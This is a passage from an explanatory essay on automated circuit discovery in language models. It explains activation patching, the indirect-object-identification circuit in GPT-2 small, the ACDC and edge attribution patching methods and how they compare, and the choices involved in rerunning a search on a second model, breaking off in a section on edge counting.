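# Rerunning automated circuit discovery on a second language model and comparing the circuits

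## What is a circuit, and why look for one again in a second model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of its work on language models concerns circuits, which are small parts of the network that are enough, or nearly enough, to carry out one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Researchers traced the first detailed circuits in language models largely by hand and have since automated much of the search. Someone who knows the circuit in one model can therefore run a search on a second model and check whether both do the task in the same way.

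### The model as a graph

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and updates those vectors layer by layer, then uses them to score every possible next token. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight, "attends" to those with large weights, and carries over some of the information stored there. The MLP block is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

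All these parts communicate through one channel, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At each position, the stream is a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each head or MLP block reads from this sum and adds its output to it. A component can therefore feed any component in a later layer directly. For example, layer 9 can read the output of layer 2 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so each head counts as a separate source.

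This lets researchers draw the model as a graph. Each node is a component, either an attention head or an MLP block. Each edge is the contribution that one component's output makes to a later component's input. That contribution is one term in a sum, so a researcher can change it and leave the other terms alone. Edges only run forward, so the graph has no loops. It has many edges, and more if the components are divided finely, for instance by treating a head's query, key and value inputs separately (the first two set where the head attends, the third what it carries over). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small.

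A circuit here is a subgraph that largely preserves the model's behaviour on one task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define it more strictly, as the minimal such subgraph. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically test only whether a set of components suffices, and don't claim that it is the smallest such set. Two different subgraphs of the same model could therefore pass the same test.

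### One task, two prompts and a patch

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the task and the circuit for it in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". The task suits this kind of work because a simple rule solves it, which is to output the name that appears only once.

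Researchers usually measure how well the model does by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

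The prompt above is the clean input. A corrupted input is a matched prompt that changes the information the answer depends on. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the answer to "John". Almost everything else stays the same, including the grammar, the length and the store, so differences between the model's two runs must come from which name is repeated.

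The choice of corruption affects which components the comparison picks up. In the pair just given, the correct answer changes in both name and position, so components that track either one show up. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the name but keeps the answer in second place, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this version traces only the name. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

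Activation patching uses the two prompts to find out whether a given component matters. Take head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting both from zero). The procedure in Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, has three runs, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of head 9.9. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.5.
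2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The model now prefers "John", and the same difference is −3.5.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of head 9.9 with the stored one and let all later layers recompute. The difference comes out at −1.4.

The patch moved the score by 2.1, and the clean and corrupted runs differ by 7, so the normalised effect is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3. An effect of 0 would mean the patch changed nothing, and 1 would mean it fully restored the clean behaviour. Patching an edge rather than a whole component means sending the replacement value to only one later component while all the others receive the original.

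One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what damage this does. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the procedure above denoising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a component needs correct input from both A and B. Restoring only A doesn't help because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one does damage. If correct input from either one is enough, restoring either helps and corrupting only one does no harm. A search that patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that the other direction would reveal.

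### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a proposed circuit, a researcher runs the clean prompt, leaves the circuit alone and corrupts everything outside it. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to carry the information that decides the answer. The usual score is faithfulness, in the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave it:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

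Here m is the performance measure, averaged over many prompts; for IOI it is the logit difference. m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score with only the circuit C intact, and m(∅) is the baseline score for the empty circuit, where every component is corrupted. The denominator is the performance lost when every component is corrupted, and the numerator is how much of that performance remains when the circuit is left intact.

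With the invented numbers from before, m(M) is 3.5. Corrupting every component makes the model behave as it does on the corrupted prompt, so m(∅) is −3.5. If the circuit scores 2.1, its faithfulness is (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8.

That 0.8 depends heavily on the floor. For this test, Marks and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a dataset, rather than patching in values from a corrupted prompt. If averaging put the floor at 0, a circuit with the same score of 2.1 would have a faithfulness of 0.6. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps both the formula and the mean ablation. Wang and colleagues subtracted no floor. Their circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% of its performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the KL divergence between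 the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, on which a perfect circuit scores 0 rather than 1. So faithfulness figures for a source model (the one whose circuit is already known) and a target model (the one on which the search is run again) are comparable only if both were computed the same way.

The ratio can also exceed 1, because a circuit can outscore the full model when the search leaves out components that work against the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for a circuit on one type of garden-path sentence (a sentence that invites a wrong first reading) and 3.48 on another. Whether a ratio above 1 makes a circuit better depends on the aim, so Mueller and colleagues use two summary scores, each taken over many circuit sizes. One rewards every gain in performance, and the other penalises any difference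 from the full model's performance, whether higher or lower.

Even a perfect faithfulness score doesn't show how much the intact model depends on a circuit. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), faithfulness measures how much performance the circuit can support, but the model may depend on it less than the score suggests because other components can compensate when it is removed. IOI is a striking example.

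### The known circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues explained IOI in GPT-2 small with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by role, meaning the function a head performs in the circuit. Four of the roles account for most of the explanation, and they are easiest to follow in the example sentence.

Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce the same signal less directly. They attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, where previous-token heads (a fifth, minor role) have recorded the name. S-inhibition heads, named for the subject S of the sentence, act at the final word. They read the signal from the second "John" and reduce the next group's attention to the repeated name. That group, the name-mover heads, also acts at the final word, where it attends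 to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

Experiments on each group support these roles. The three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They also copy names in general. When fed a name directly, they put it among their five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers patched the paths from the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

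They also tested what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Altering the position information in those heads' output produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The heads therefore mainly pass on the position of the first "John".

Of the remaining two roles, negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the correct answer. The researchers found the other role, backup name-mover heads, when they disabled all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that normally do little of the name movers' work had taken it over. A search that removes one head at a time could therefore easily underrate the name movers.

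The circuit may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues looked for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads produced small discrepancies, but a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the discrepancy found values of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore a good but imperfect reference for comparison with a new one.

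### Why search again?

All of this was found in GPT-2 small. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a circuit in one instance tells us about instances that nobody has examined. Without further evidence, I think the safe answer is "not much", since many different computations could implement the same simple rule.

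Two models that can do the same task may do it with different circuits. Mueller and colleagues measured IOI accuracy in four models and found 99% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 92% for GPT-2 small, 83% for Gemma-2 2B and 71% for Llama-3.1 8B. These figures don't show how each model does the task, and the researchers warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a hint of such differences within the GPT-2 family. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they found a small set of heads that directly influence the output, as in GPT-2 small, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

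In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the term "universality" for the extent to which similar circuits form in different models. If circuits are universal, work on small models carries over to large ones that nobody has analyzed; if not, researchers must interpret each model afresh for each task. Running the search on a target model tests universality because the search scores the target's edges by their effect on the target's output, without using the location of the source model's circuit.

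Automated circuit discovery returns a list of heads and edges, such as head 9.9 and its connection to the output, but these labels only identify parts of the model that was searched. Head 9.9 in a second model may do something unrelated, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, and a smaller model may have no layer 9 at all. The number of labels two circuits share therefore doesn't show whether they implement the same mechanism. To compare them, a researcher needs another way to decide which parts of one circuit correspond to which parts of the other.

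## How do the automated methods find a circuit?

Before an automated search starts, a researcher picks a task, writes clean and corrupted prompts for it, and decides how finely to divide the model into components. Two approaches are common. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) patches edges one at a time and deletes the ones that make little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, then keep the edges with the largest estimates. The two approaches can return different circuits for the same model and task, so anyone comparing circuits across models needs to know what each approach can miss.

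### ACDC deletes edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to copy what researchers had been doing by hand, which was to start at the output, find the components that feed it, and work backwards from there. The search first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. Set the current circuit H equal to the full graph G, and list the components from the output back to the input.
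2. Take the next component v on the list, and go through each earlier component w that feeds it.
3. Corrupt the edge from w to v, along with every edge deleted so far. Run the model on the clean prompts and measure how far its predictions are from the full model's.
4. If that distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. Stop when every edge has had its turn, and return H.

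The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the prompts. For one prompt it is

D(G‖H) = Σ p_G(t) · log( p_G(t) / p_H(t) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token t, p_G(t) is the probability that the full model gives that token, and p_H(t) is the probability it gets when only the edges in H are intact. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The test in step 4 is then

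D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

A larger τ deletes more edges and leaves a smaller circuit, and researchers have to choose it anew for each model.

Most work on indirect object identification (IOI) uses the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues tried it with ACDC, but a search that rewards a high logit difference removes the heads that work against the right answer. With this measure, ACDC never recovered the negative name-mover heads of GPT-2 small at any threshold. KL divergence avoids this problem because it penalises a change in either direction. It also works for any next-token task because it doesn't require specifying a right and a wrong answer.

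The test looks only at the rise caused by the latest deletion, so small losses can add up. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives an idea of how much. Its thresholds for five models lay between 0.00025 and 0.0016, yet the circuits chosen with them diverged from the full models by 0.24 to 0.50, hundreds of times more. (The formula printed there compares the total divergence with τ, rather than the rise. A search that followed it literally would have stopped deleting long before 0.24, so the reported circuits fit the original rule better.)

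### Two redundant edges

Because each test depends on earlier deletions, the order of testing can change the result. Suppose heads A and B both send the same signal to head C, and C needs it from only one of them. The full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. If both edges are corrupted, each name gets 0.5, and the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Let τ be 0.05.

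If ACDC tests A→C first, corrupting that edge doesn't raise the divergence, because B still supplies the signal, so ACDC removes the edge. When it then tests B→C, corrupting that edge as well raises the divergence to 0.37, so ACDC keeps it and the circuit runs through B. If ACDC tests B→C first, it removes B→C and keeps A→C, and the circuit runs through A.

The choice also affects which upstream edges ACDC keeps. If A has no other route to the output, its incoming edges can no longer affect the predictions, and ACDC will delete them all when it gets to them. An arbitrary choice near the output can therefore remove a whole branch of the circuit. Whichever choice ACDC makes, the resulting circuit is faithful but leaves out half of what the model does.

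Conmy and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer they built to output 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y come from two heads and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if either x or y is 1. ACDC found only one of the two heads. Subnetwork probing, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, also found only one and included some unnecessary nodes. A third method, which ranks components by gradients, found neither head.

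The default search order runs from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. In a two-layer model that repeats earlier sequences, going through the heads in increasing order produced better circuits. Since head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, a researcher has no basis for choosing the head order in a new model. Slight changes in the prompts can also alter the search's decisions, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers as one explanation for why repeated searches disagree.

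### What ACDC recovered in GPT-2 small

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits that researchers had already found by hand. For IOI they used 50 prompts from a single template. The corrupted prompts used three different names (Alice and Bob go to the store, and Charlie hands over the milk), so no name repeats and there is no right answer. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, including name-mover and S-inhibition heads. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, and they are enough to do the task. Conmy and colleagues list previous-token heads as found in one passage and as missing in another.

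With a much lower threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of about 33,000 edges. This larger circuit did contain negative name movers and previous-token heads, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. ACDC may have included those heads by mistake, or the hand-found circuit may be missing them.

The other test on GPT-2 small was the greater-than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should choose a number above 17. ACDC found 68 edges, all of them in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types. This is strong evidence of precision but weaker evidence of completeness, because the hand-found circuit, as Conmy and colleagues coded it, has 262 edges, and ACDC found about a quarter of them.

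They also swept the threshold and recorded, at each setting, the share of known edges ACDC found and the share of other edges it wrongly kept. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for guessing. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than, while subnetwork probing scored 0.82 and 0.81. With each task's own measure instead of KL divergence, ACDC's scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46.

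Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits are imperfect, so they also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from written programs, where the true circuit is certain. ACDC recovered both circuits exactly when it replaced the values on deleted edges with zeros. It scored 0.68 and 0.20 in its usual setting, which replaces them with values from corrupted inputs. I take these results as evidence that ACDC can find a real circuit under suitable settings, but they don't show that settings that suited one model will work on a new one.

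### EAP estimates every edge at once

ACDC needs a forward pass through the model for every edge it tests. GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges, and bigger models have more edges and slower passes. Conmy and colleagues finished their coarse IOI search in 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, but searches that divided the heads more finely and kept over a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used about 736 GPU-hours for all its extraction work, which included extracting 75 circuits from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

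Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided most of this cost by estimating the effect of each patch. Let e be the vector that component u contributes to the input of component v. On the clean prompt it has the value e_clean, and on the corrupted prompt e_corr. Let L(e) be the performance measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of this one contribution, with everything else in the clean run left to follow as usual. Patching the edge changes L by L(e_corr) − L(e_clean). A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

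L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∇L(e_clean)

and so

EAP score = (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∇L(e_clean)

The gradient ∇L(e_clean) lists how fast L changes as each entry of the vector increases. The ᵀ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If the patch would change a two-entry contribution by (−1, 1), and the gradient is (0.6, 0.1), the estimated effect is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5. EAP uses the slope at the clean value as if it stayed constant all the way to the corrupted value.

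EAP needs one forward pass on the clean prompts, one on the corrupted prompts, and one backward pass, however many edges there are. A single backward pass is enough because the residual stream makes the input to v a sum. Changing one contribution changes the sum by the same amount, so all edges into the same input of v share one gradient, and the backward pass computes these gradients for the whole model. ACDC tests each edge once, so its number of passes grows in proportion to the number of edges, which is at most roughly the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues overstate this growth when they describe it as exponential in the number of nodes.

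The paper compared the two methods on IOI, greater-than and a task that involves completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. EAP had the higher AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the higher AUC on the third. EAP's results seem odd at first, because it only approximates the patching that ACDC does, and not very accurately. On the documentation task, EAP scores explained just 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to overestimate them by about a factor of two.

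AUC is also a flawed measure, because it scores a method on finding the same edges as earlier researchers, whether or not the resulting circuit works. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit, and measured its faithfulness as 0%. Faithfulness was 51% in the same test for greater-than, so a few missing edges can evidently break a circuit that contains most of the right components.

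### When the gradient vanishes

EAP fails most clearly when L is flat at the clean value but not further away. Take a single number a in place of the vector, and let

f(a) = min(a, 1)

so that f rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Suppose a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching changes the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. At a = 3 the slope is 0, and EAP gives (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. It treats an edge that determines the whole output as worthless.

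Averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 3 corrects this error. The slope is 1 on the first third of the path and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1/3, and (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1. This is exactly the true effect, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the function's total change. The same correction works when EAP overestimates an effect. If a were 0.5 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, EAP would give 2.5 × 1 = 2.5, although the true effect is 0.5. The average slope is 0.2, which gives the correct value, 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

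KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge at once. It compares the model's predictions with those from the clean, unpatched run, so on that run it is 0, its lowest possible value. The slope at a minimum is zero, so EAP would score every edge as 0. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use other measures, such as the logit difference.

Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for averaging slopes along a path, and named the result EAP-IG. The score of the edge from u to v is

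EAP-IG score = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ ∂L( z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) ) / ∂z_v, summed over k = 1, …, m

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, so the first bracket is the same difference as in EAP. The symbols z and z′ without a subscript are the two prompts as sequences of token vectors. The expression inside L is a blend of the two prompts, which moves closer to the clean one as k increases. The model runs on each of the m blends, and ∂L/∂z_v is the gradient at the input of v. The sum divided by m is the average gradient. With m = 1 the only "blend" is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP. (Hanna and colleagues take L to be a loss, where lower is better. This flips the signs of the scores but leaves their sizes alone.)

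They recommend m = 5, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP but still far faster than patching every edge. Five steps are too few for an accurate average. In the example above, the steps would put a at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point only, so the estimate would be −0.6 rather than −1. But a search only needs to rank the edges, and −0.6 is enough to keep this edge from being overlooked. On GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues saw little difference between values of m above 2. They also found that EAP-IG didn't consistently estimate true patching effects with less error than EAP, but it was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges.

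### Interpolating inputs or activations

The formula above blends the prompts, and the model computes all its activations from the blend. Marks and colleagues instead set a component's output directly to a mixture of its clean and corrupted values, and average the gradients over several mixtures. Components in different layers need separate runs, since changing an early layer would also change the later ones. With m steps and n layers, this takes on the order of m × n passes rather than m. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, five steps would take about 60 passes instead of 5. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions produced similarly faithful circuits on six tasks.

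The versions can still disagree about redundant components. The tiny transformer with two redundant heads outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which equals min(x + y, 1), where x and y are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either edge alone has no effect, and EAP scores both edges 0. If blending the prompts moves x and y from 0 to 1 together, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each edge scores −0.5. Blending one head's output while the other stays at its clean value of 1 keeps x + y at 1 or above, so both edges score 0. In this idealised case, ACDC keeps one of the redundant edges, EAP-IG on inputs can keep both, and the other methods may lose both.

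EAP-IG has further variants, and their results differ enough that a result for EAP-IG means little without the name of the variant. One of the simplest averages the gradient on the clean prompt with the gradient on the corrupted prompt, with no blends in between. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as the five-step version on every task except subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Another variant, from the AutoCircuit software library, blends all the activations at once and did worse than theirs on five of the six tasks.

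### From scores to a circuit

ACDC outputs a circuit, but EAP and EAP-IG output only a score for each edge. Syed and colleagues ranked the edges by absolute score and kept the top k. Using the absolute value matters because an edge that works against the right answer still contributes to the model's behavior.

Top-k selection looks at each edge in isolation, so it can return pieces that don't connect. Imagine a model with two routes from input to output:

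- input → A (score 0.1), A → B (0.9), B → output (0.05)
- input → C (0.4), C → output (0.3)

With k = 3, the selected edges are A → B, input → C and C → output. A → B has the highest score but is useless here, because every input to A is corrupt, leaving it no clean information to pass on, and no selected edge carries B's output further. Removing A → B leaves a circuit of two edges, although the researcher asked for three.

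Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It starts with only the output in the circuit and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already there, together with the component that edge comes from. In the example it would first add C → output, then input → C, then B → output. Every component then has a path to the output, but B has no input, so with a limit of three edges the search wastes B → output. With a limit of five it would also add A → B and input → A, which completes the second route. If the search ran forwards from the input, every component would have an input but some might have no path to the output.

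When Hanna and colleagues removed the stranded parts from EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, no edges remained in the circuits of 100 and 200 edges. Of 1,000 selected edges, 807 remained, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. The main cause was that EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low, and without that edge many heads had no clean input. The greedy search didn't help because the scores were wrong.

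### Which method finds better circuits?

Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was largest on subject-verb agreement and on naming categories (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on true patching effects quickly passed 0.8. In their tests on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two differed. The tests did not include ACDC.

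*MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, covers more models and tasks. Its circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes. Zero is best, and circuits made of random edges score about 0.7. EAP-IG on inputs did best on average on both of the benchmark's summary scores, but its lead over plain EAP is modest. Over the 11 reported combinations of model and task, the mean CMD works out at 0.068 for EAP-IG on inputs, 0.075 for EAP, and 0.095 for EAP-IG on activations. Most of the difference between the first two comes from IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG on inputs 0.02. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, EAP did better, scoring 0.18 against 0.22 for EAP-IG on inputs.

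Patching every edge exactly did not reliably beat the estimates. On IOI, it had the best score in GPT-2 small (0.02) but a very poor one in Qwen (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran it on fewer prompts, since it is so slow. They also note that exact patching measures each edge on its own, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are corrupted together. ACDC takes earlier deletions into account, but they didn't include it in their comparison.

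However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared ACDC and EAP-IG directly and found that ACDC did better. On Pythia models above 160 million parameters, with circuits of matched size, ACDC recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, and EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15%.

| | Mueller and colleagues | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | EAP, EAP-IG, exact edge patching and others, without ACDC | ACDC and EAP-IG |
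| Tasks | IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice and science questions | Copying a token from earlier in a random sequence |
| Models | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B |
| Circuit size | Ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of edges | Matched to ACDC's circuits, about 3% to 9% of edges |
| Score | Logit difference, relative to the full model | Share of the full model's accuracy |

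The two results don't strictly conflict, since a method can outperform every other method in the benchmark and still do worse than one the benchmark didn't include. But a circuit that recovers 2% of accuracy has basically failed, and the benchmark gave no reason to expect that.

The choice of score may be part of the explanation. Logit difference compares two tokens, while accuracy requires the right token to have the highest logit in the entire vocabulary. If a circuit gives the right token a logit of 12, the wrong answer 8, and an unrelated word 12.5, the logit difference favors the right answer by 4, but the prediction is wrong. In each study, the winning method also searched with a measure close to the one used to judge it. ACDC is designed to preserve the probabilities of all tokens, which helps with accuracy. The benchmark's attribution methods estimate effects on the logit difference,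 which the benchmark also uses to score circuits.

Circuit size also matters, because CMD is an area over the fraction of edges kept, and circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of that range. By the published formula, a method that failed completely at every size up to 5% and was perfect from 10% upwards would get a CMD of about 0.07. EAP-IG on inputs scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on IOI, so it can't have failed that badly there, but several of its scores on the question-answering tasks are high enough that it could have. Two of the three Pythia circuits are this small, at 4.3% and 2.6% of edges. Matching the sizes to ACDC's circuits also gave ACDC an advantage, because its threshold had been chosen for a good balance between size and divergence. EAP-IG might have done well with only somewhat more edges, but a comparison at one size can't test that.

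*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the problem to disconnected edges, which top-k selection can produce. This seems plausible to me, given how EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement failed. Mueller and colleagues allowed edges to be chosen either by top score or by greedy search, which may have reduced the problem in their results.

The copying task may also be harder for gradient methods. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces all five repeated tokens, whereas the benchmark's corrupted IOI prompts change a single name. Hanna and colleagues suspect that five steps are enough for EAP-IG because its clean and corrupted activations are usually close together, but that is less likely when five tokens change. If several heads can do the copying,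 their edges will also look unimportant when each is scored separately. The Pythia family alone is a less likely explanation, since EAP-IG compared well with EAP on Pythia-2.8B, although Hanna and colleagues didn't test very small circuits on that model.

To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run both methods on the same models and tasks, at several circuit sizes, with both scores and both ways of selecting edges. Until then, I wouldn't assume that a method's ranking on one task carries over to another. A compromise that takes less work is to use both methods, as Syed and colleagues recommend. They first discarded low-scoring edges with EAP and then ran ACDC on the rest, which recovered the known documentation circuit better than EAP alone. But ACDC can't restore an edge that EAP has discarded, so an edge with a vanishing gradient would still be lost. Using EAP-IG for the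 first stage would reduce that risk.

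## What has to be chosen afresh when the method is run on a new model?

A researcher who knows the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small can look for one in another model using the same task and search method. The researcher still has to check that the new model can do the task, decide what its nodes and edges are, and choose when the search should stop. These choices affect the result, so the search can find different-looking circuits in two models that have the same mechanism.

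### Can the target do the task?

A search ranks a model's edges and returns a circuit even if the model fails at the task, but that circuit can't explain an ability the model lacks. GPT-2 small does well on IOI, for example, but Mueller and colleagues found that it correctly answered only 6% of simple four-option questions about an object's colour and none of their addition problems.

Faithfulness also becomes unreliable, because it divides by the gap between the full model's score and the baseline's. If those scores are 0.1 and −0.1, the gap is 0.2, and a chance shift of 0.1 in the circuit's score changes its faithfulness by 0.5. CircuitKIT, a software library introduced in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), reports faithfulness as invalid when the gap is close to zero or has the wrong sign.

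Researchers have no agreed standard for how well a model must perform a task before they interpret its circuit. Tigges and colleagues tested every model's behaviour first, and they regard circuits from early in training, when performance is poor, as generally not meaningful. For a subject-verb agreement task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* set two requirements in advance. Each model had to prefer the right verb at least 90% of the time in every condition, and this rate could vary by at most 5 percentage points between conditions. Pythia-160m exceeded the 5-point limit by half a point, but the researchers kept it and reported the exception.

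The check should use the same prompts and the same kind of score as the search. On IOI, for example, a model that answers "them" fails Mueller and colleagues' accuracy test but may still have a good logit difference.

Small changes to the prompts can matter even more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Pythia-160m copied the right token at least 92.9% of the time when the prompt repeated five random tokens. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested the same size of model on sequences that repeat a single token. The model did worse than chance, and removing up to 20 heads caused no meaningful damage, so the paper concluded that it had no measurable circuit for the task. Anyone who tested Pythia-160m's performance on the first kind of prompt and then ran circuit discovery on the second would be looking for a circuit that may not exist.

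The researcher may also have to rewrite the prompts for the new model's tokenizer. The searches compare clean and corrupted activations position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens.

### What are the target's nodes and edges?

The number of edges depends partly on the model and partly on how finely the researcher divides it. Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, gives a simple case. Take a model with L layers, each with H heads and one MLP block, and give every component a single input. The number of edges is then

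edges = (H + 1)² · L(L − 1)/2 + 2(H + 1)L + 1

The first term counts every pair of components in different layers. The second counts the edges that connect each component to the model's input and output, and the 1 is the direct edge from input to output. With 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, Pythia-160m has 169 × 66 + 312 + 1 = 11,467 edges, the number *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports.

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m have the same number of layers and heads. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. Counted the same way, Pythia-160m would have 32,347 edges. A researcher who compared the published totals could easily mistake a difference in how edges were counted for a difference between the models.

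The convention accounts for all but 144 of the extra edges. The rest come from the order of computation within a layer. In GPT-2, the heads write to the residual stream before the MLP block in the same layer reads from it, so each of the 144 heads has an edge to that block. Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel:

x_(l+1) = x_l + Attn(LN(x_l)) + MLP(LN(x_l))

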